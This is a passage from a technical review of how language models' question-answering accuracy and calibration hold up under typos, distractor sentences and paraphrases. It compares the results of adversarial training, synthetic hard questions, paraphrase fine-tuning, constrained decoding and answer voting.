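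High consistency does not make a model reliable unless it is also accurate. Six of the 34 models that Lunardi and colleagues tested had almost the same scores as each other on every benchmark, such as 22% on ARC and 25% on HellaSwag. They most likely chose the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent but useless. This would also explain why more accurate models were less consistent among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51) but more consistent among larger ones (0.79), a result that puzzled the researchers.

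### Do a model's probabilities show which answers to trust?

A system doesn't have to act on every answer. If the model's probabilities are sound, the system can pass doubtful cases to a person. Yu and colleagues therefore measured in their French tests how typos, missing accents and missing apostrophes affected the probabilities as well as the answers. They used two scores, both of which are better when lower. If $p_i(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to option $y$ of question $i$, and $y_i$ is the right option, then

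$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{y}\big(p_i(y)-\mathbf{1}[y=y_i]\big)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log p_i(y_i).$$

If a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, its Brier score on the question is 0.12 and its log loss is 0.36. If a typo lowers the right option to 0.4 and raises the others to 0.2 each, the model still answers correctly and accuracy doesn't change, but the Brier score rises to 0.48 and the log loss to 0.92. Log loss can penalize confident errors more heavily, because it grows without limit as the probability of the right option approaches zero, while the Brier score of a question never exceeds 2.

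The table shows how the heavier of the two levels of edits changed the results, averaged over the three kinds of edit.

| Model | Accuracy lost, in points | Rise in Brier score | Rise in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.7 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.3 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.2 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.6 | 0.011 | 0.024 |

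In both families, larger models lost less accuracy, but their probabilities sometimes worsened more. Qwen3-32B lost about half as much accuracy as Qwen3-14B, yet both of its probability scores worsened more. In the Gemma family, log loss rose most in the largest model. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would therefore overestimate how much a larger model protects a system that relies on probabilities. But the differences are small, and none of the Gemma models' changes was statistically significant, so the results give no reason to think that size makes probabilities more fragile.

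Typos were also a minor problem compared with the models' usual overconfidence. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. On unedited text, the average gap between probability and accuracy was 4 to 6 points for the Qwen models and 16 to 24 points for the Gemma models. The edits never widened this gap by as much as one point.

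Yu and colleagues corrected the probabilities with a single number per model, the temperature $T$. If $s_y$ is the model's score for option $y$, the corrected probability is

$$p_T(y) = \frac{e^{s_y/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing which option is most probable. $T$ was chosen on unedited questions and then applied to edited ones. For Gemma-3-27B under the heavier edits, this lowered log loss from 0.897 to 0.605, an improvement about twelve times as large as the harm from the edits. A developer can therefore calibrate a model on clean text and expect much of the benefit to carry over to text with typos, at least for multiple-choice questions like these. Free answers have no fixed list of options to assign such probabilities to.

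The probabilities also indicate which answers are fragile. In all six models, right answers became wrong most often in the quarter of cases where the two most probable options had been closest in probability. But low probabilities are less dependable when the text contains errors. When Qwen3-14B gave its answer a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, it was right 50.9% of the time on unedited text but only 33.6% under the heavier edits. Between 0.8 and 1.0, accuracy at a given probability hardly changed, so typos would hardly reduce the accuracy of a system that acts on its own only when the probability is in that range.

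## Can training or input repair make models less sensitive?

The most direct remedy is to train a model on the perturbations that cause its errors. This usually raises its score on those perturbations, but the model may only have learned to recognise the method used to make them.

### Learning to ignore the last sentence

Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on passages with AddSent distractors. It then did well on AddSent, but its F1 fell by more than 30% when they moved the distractor to the start of the passage and used different fake answers.

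Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, blame two clues in the training data that let a model reject the distractor without checking what it claims. AddSent always puts the distractor at the end of the passage, so a model can learn that the last sentence rarely contains the answer. It also uses one fixed fake answer for each answer type, such as "Chicago" for places, so a model can learn never to choose "Chicago".

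Their program, AddSentDiverse, removes both clues. It inserts the distractor at a random position and takes the fake answer from another SQuAD question with the same type of answer. A place name that is a fake answer in one training example can therefore be the right answer in another. Wang and Bansal tested this on an extended version of BiDAF with pretrained word representations. In the two training sets that included distractors, 20% of the examples had one. The scores are F1.

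| Test | Trained on SQuAD only | With AddSent | With AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| AddSent distractor at the end | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| At the start | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| At a random position | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| At the start, with new fake answers | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

The model trained on AddSent lost 28 points when the distractor moved from the end to the start, and another 5 when the fake answers changed too. Position was therefore the more important clue. A model trained with distractors at the start also did worse when they moved, dropping from 79.81 to 60.22 when they were at the end.

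AddSentDiverse removed nearly all of this dependence, but every test in the table still adds a statement made from an altered question. Other clues may remain, since a fake answer taken from a random article will often have nothing to do with the subject of the passage. The results show that the training carries over to new positions and new fake answers, but not that it would protect a model against the false documents of Jiang and Bansal or a misleading sentence written by a person.

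Wang and Bansal also gave the model two extra signals for each word, which indicated whether a synonym or an antonym of it occurred in the other text (the passage for a word in the question, and the question for a word in the passage). The signals raised the AddSent score by about 2 points both without training on distractors (from 42.45 to 44.60) and with it (from 76.95 to 78.91). These scores don't support Wang and Bansal's claim that the signals improve robustness only in combination with such training. The combination did recover the point that the model had lost on ordinary questions when trained on distractors.

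### Hard questions written by a program

Instead of imitating one perturbation, a developer can train a model on a wide range of difficult questions. AdversarialQA is a collection of questions about SQuAD passages for which crowdworkers tried to find wording that a model could not answer. It has three parts, written against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Such questions are expensive to collect, so Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, built a program to write more of them. It works in three steps:

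1. A network marks spans in a passage that could be answers to a question.
2. BART, a generative model trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions and on AdversarialQA, writes a question for each span.
3. Six question-answering models answer the new question. If at least five give the intended answer, the program keeps the question. Otherwise, if at least two agree with each other, their answer replaces the intended one. If no two agree, the program discards the question.

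The third step matters because a generated question often doesn't fit its intended answer. When the researchers trained a model on generated questions alone, filtering and relabelling them raised its F1 from 46.8 to 58.7 on the questions written to fool BERT.

The final model, SynQA, is RoBERTa-large trained on 314,811 generated questions and then on the human-written questions from SQuAD and AdversarialQA. In a live trial, crowdworkers were randomly assigned to a model and earned a bonus for every question it got wrong. An expert checked the supposed errors. The last column gives the error rate in this trial, averaged over the workers.

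| Training data | F1, written against BiDAF | F1, against BERT | F1, against RoBERTa | Errors in the live trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| Both, and generated questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |

Gains on the test set were a poor guide to how models did against new human opponents in the live trial. Adding AdversarialQA raised F1 by 10 to 27 points on test questions collected in the same way as the training questions, but lowered the error rate against new opponents by only 3 points. The generated questions raised F1 by just 2 to 5 points but halved the error rate. Only 30 to 40 people tested each model, so the error rates are somewhat uncertain.

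These results measure performance on hard new questions, not sensitivity to small changes in existing ones. To test that sensitivity, the researchers used CheckList, a set of short tests that each target one skill or one kind of change. The figures below are failure rates, so lower is better.

| Test | SQuAD | With AdversarialQA | With generated questions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped in the question | 12.5% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
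| "What is" shortened to "What's" | 3.6% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Random sentence added to the passage | 14.9% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| "Not" in the question only | 85.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| "Very", "a little" and similar words | 70.8% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| Comparison with opposite adjectives | 99.7% | 72.8% | 81.6% |
| Who did what to whom, with three people | 96.2% | 96.9% | 90.8% |
| "The former" and "the latter" | 93.9% | 94.7% | 99.4% |

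The first three rows are the most encouraging evidence that robustness can carry over. The generated questions roughly halved the failures caused by typos and added sentences, although the program was not designed to produce either. This may be partly because the model became better at the task. Its F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions rose from 90.2 to 94.3, and a better model gives fewer answers that a small change can make wrong.

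The last four rows show that much harder training didn't fix some basic failures. A model was told that Rebecca and Maria are friends and that "the former is an educator", but it answered "Maria" when asked who the educator was. The test of opposite adjectives is less convincing. In one item, Emma is more cautious than Ethan, and the expected conclusion is that Ethan is braver. That doesn't follow, since a brave person can be cautious.

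### Training a model to expect paraphrases

Gan and Ng retrained reading models on paraphrased questions in 2019. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, applied the idea to generative models and multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased questions from MMLU, ARC and two other benchmarks, which gave three wordings per question, counting the original. Llama-3.1-8B then answered every wording with the options in eight different orders.

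Choi counted a wording as fully solved if Llama was right in all eight orders. He kept a question only if Llama had fully solved one or two of its three wordings. This left 3,134 general-knowledge questions and 7,140 mathematics questions on which Llama had been inconsistent.

His measure of consistency starts from a model's accuracy on each of the three wordings. If $s_i$ is the standard deviation of these three accuracies for question $i$, the score over $n$ questions is

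$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\right).$$

A higher score means more consistent answers, and an increase of 1 means the average deviation has halved. As with other measures of consistency, a model can score well by being reliably wrong. In mathematics, Mistral-7B was right 34% of the time but got a better consistency score than Llama, which was right 74% of the time.

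For the fine-tuning, Choi wrote a prompt instructing the model to restate the question, paraphrase it and check that the same option is still correct. He trained three small models on 70% of the questions and tested them on another 15%. The table converts his scores back into average deviations, in percentage points.

| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Deviation before | Deviation after |
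|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The choice of questions probably inflated Llama's improvement of about 6 points. Choi selected questions on which Llama had been inconsistent, so almost any further training would make it look more consistent on them, just as people picked for an unusually bad test result tend to do better the next time. Choi did not use Mistral or Qwen to select the questions, and their results range from 2.0 points better to 1.2 points worse.

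The fine-tuned models also answered with the special prompt, which makes them write a paraphrase first, while the original models got an ordinary one. Some of the gain may therefore come from the prompt rather than the training. Testing the original models with the special prompt would separate the two effects.

The study also does not show whether the gains carry over to paraphrases from other sources. Gemini and Claude wrote the paraphrases in both the training and the test questions, so a fine-tuned model could have adapted to their style. A fair test would need paraphrases from a third model or, better, from people.

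### Does protection against one change carry over to another?

A direct test requires training a model on one perturbation and testing it on the others. *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2023) does this with a task close to question answering. The model receives a statement and a table of facts, such as the box at the top of a Wikipedia article, and must decide whether the table supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither.

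The researchers changed the statements in five ways. Typos and paraphrases are meant to preserve the meaning. Negations, new numbers and new place names usually change it, which may also change the correct answer. They took RoBERTa-large, already trained on the ordinary task, and trained it further on 500 examples of one type of change or 500 of each type.

| Further training | Original statements | Typos | Paraphrases | Negation | Numbers | Places |
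|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 57.3% | 67.1% | 46.9% | 67.2% | 70.2% |
| Typos | 75.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 43.7% | 64.3% | 66.0% |
| Paraphrases | 73.6% | 58.3% | 66.8% | 40.8% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Negation | 66.9% | 52.8% | 62.4% | 71.9% | 69.6% | 69.7% |
| Numbers | 62.1% | 47.3% | 57.6% | 49.6% | 85.4% | 83.0% |
| Places | 55.8% | 47.4% | 53.5% | 53.9% | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| All five, mixed | 72.6% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 82.0% | 80.5% |

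Training on changed numbers also protected the model against changed place names, a similar kind of change, and vice versa. But training on new place names lowered accuracy by 10 points on statements with typos and by 17 on unchanged statements. This may be because replacing a number or place often makes a statement false, so the model learned to predict contradictions too often.

Mixing all five kinds avoided most of this damage, and Gupta and colleagues recommend it because it raised accuracy by an average of 8.5 points. However, the whole gain came from changes to negation, numbers and places. Accuracy on typos and paraphrases, the two changes that shouldn't affect the answer, fell slightly. Training on paraphrases didn't even improve accuracy on paraphrases. In this experiment the model became better at detecting changes of meaning, which reduces overstability, but it did not become less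 oversensitive.

When the researchers trained the model on the five kinds one after another, it partly forgot the earlier ones. The average result ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 4.4, depending on the order of training.

Today's models were trained on far more varied text than RoBERTa was, including plenty of misspelled and oddly spaced text. This may well have made them less sensitive to typos and spacing changes, but it has not made them immune. In tests for *Brittlebench*, such changes still lowered the accuracy of even the largest models by several points, and commercial models lost about as much as open ones.

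### What can a user do without retraining the model?

People who use a model through a company's interface often can't retrain it, but they can change its input or how its answers are chosen. Some of these methods cost much more than others.

| Method | Extra cost for each question | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only the option letters as output | Almost none | A fixed list of options, and access to token probabilities |
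| Put perturbed examples in the prompt | A longer prompt | The user knows what kind of noise to expect |
| Have a model rewrite the question first | One more call to a model | The rewriting keeps every fact |
| Vote over five wordings | Four rewordings and four more answers | The model is right under most wordings |

**Limiting the output.** Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, studied irregular spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:". Their method subtracts a penalty from the probability of every token that isn't an allowed answer, adds up the results over the steps of the reply, and picks the token with the highest total. They combined this with a prompt that lists the allowed answers.

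On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options, spacing noise lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 62.1% to 34.3%, and the combined method raised it to 56.1%. Gemma-3-1B fell from 43.0% to zero and recovered to over 40%. Guessing among five options would score 20%, so a score of zero means Gemma's answers were no longer in a form the scoring program accepted. The method repairs the form of the answer and does not help with free-form answers. It does much the same as the old way of scoring MMLU, which compares the probabilities of the option letters.

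**Perturbed examples.** Many prompts contain a few solved problems for the model to imitate. Zheng and Saparov gave GPT-3.5 eight such examples and perturbed some or all of them. On GSM8K, perturbing all eight raised accuracy on problems with the same kind of perturbation by 3.5 points on average, with gains from 1.1 to 11.4. These figures cover synonyms, repeated sentences and problems that already state an intermediate result. In the last case, the examples may only teach the model to use the stated result rather than make it more robust.

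Misspelled examples did not help the model solve misspelled problems. Zheng and Saparov suspect this is because it had already seen many typos in training. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of clean examples from none to five, scores rose but the loss from typos stayed nearly the same.

Gupta and colleagues report larger benefits for GPT-3.5 on their table task, but much of the improvement comes from adding examples of any kind. Across the five kinds of changed statement, the model averaged 57.6% with no examples and 64.2% with clean examples that showed the reasoning. A prompt that described typos and gave examples of them raised the average to 67.1%. The prompts for the other four kinds of change gave 61.2 to 63.2%, less than the clean examples did. With 300 statements per test, the typo prompt's 3-point advantage over clean examples is at most weak evidence that it works better.

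**Rewriting the question.** A model that rewrites a question can damage it, as the failed attempts to repair typos in word problems showed. Rewriting may still help with clumsy but correctly spelled questions. *Brittlebench* suggests that a model's paraphrase may make a question easier, either because it standardises the language or because models do better with text that a model wrote. That would help users, but it would also make tests based on such paraphrases too easy. When the fault is known, like the missing question marks in *NoiseQA*, a fixed rule is safer because it doesn't change the words.

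**Voting.** The last method asks the same question in several wordings and takes the most common answer. Suppose that a model is right under a share $a$ of wordings, that the wordings are independent, and that all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. With five wordings, the vote is right with probability

$$V(a) = 10a^3(1-a)^2 + 5a^4(1-a) + a^5.$$

For $a = 0.6$ this gives 68%, but for $a = 0.4$ it gives 32%. Voting therefore strengthens whatever answer the model already tends to give, right or wrong. In practice, wrong answers often differ from each other, so the right one can win with fewer than half the votes.

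The paraphrase tests by Faghih and colleagues give an idea of how much voting helps, although they took the most frequent mark for each question, not the most frequent answer. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, this recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to paraphrasing but did no better than asking once in the original wording. Voting can therefore make up for an awkward wording, but a user who has already asked clearly would pay about five times as much for no gain in accuracy.

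Voting over rewordings of the question helps weak models less, because they answer fewer questions correctly under most wordings. It also does little against a distractor, because the model receives the same misleading sentence every time.
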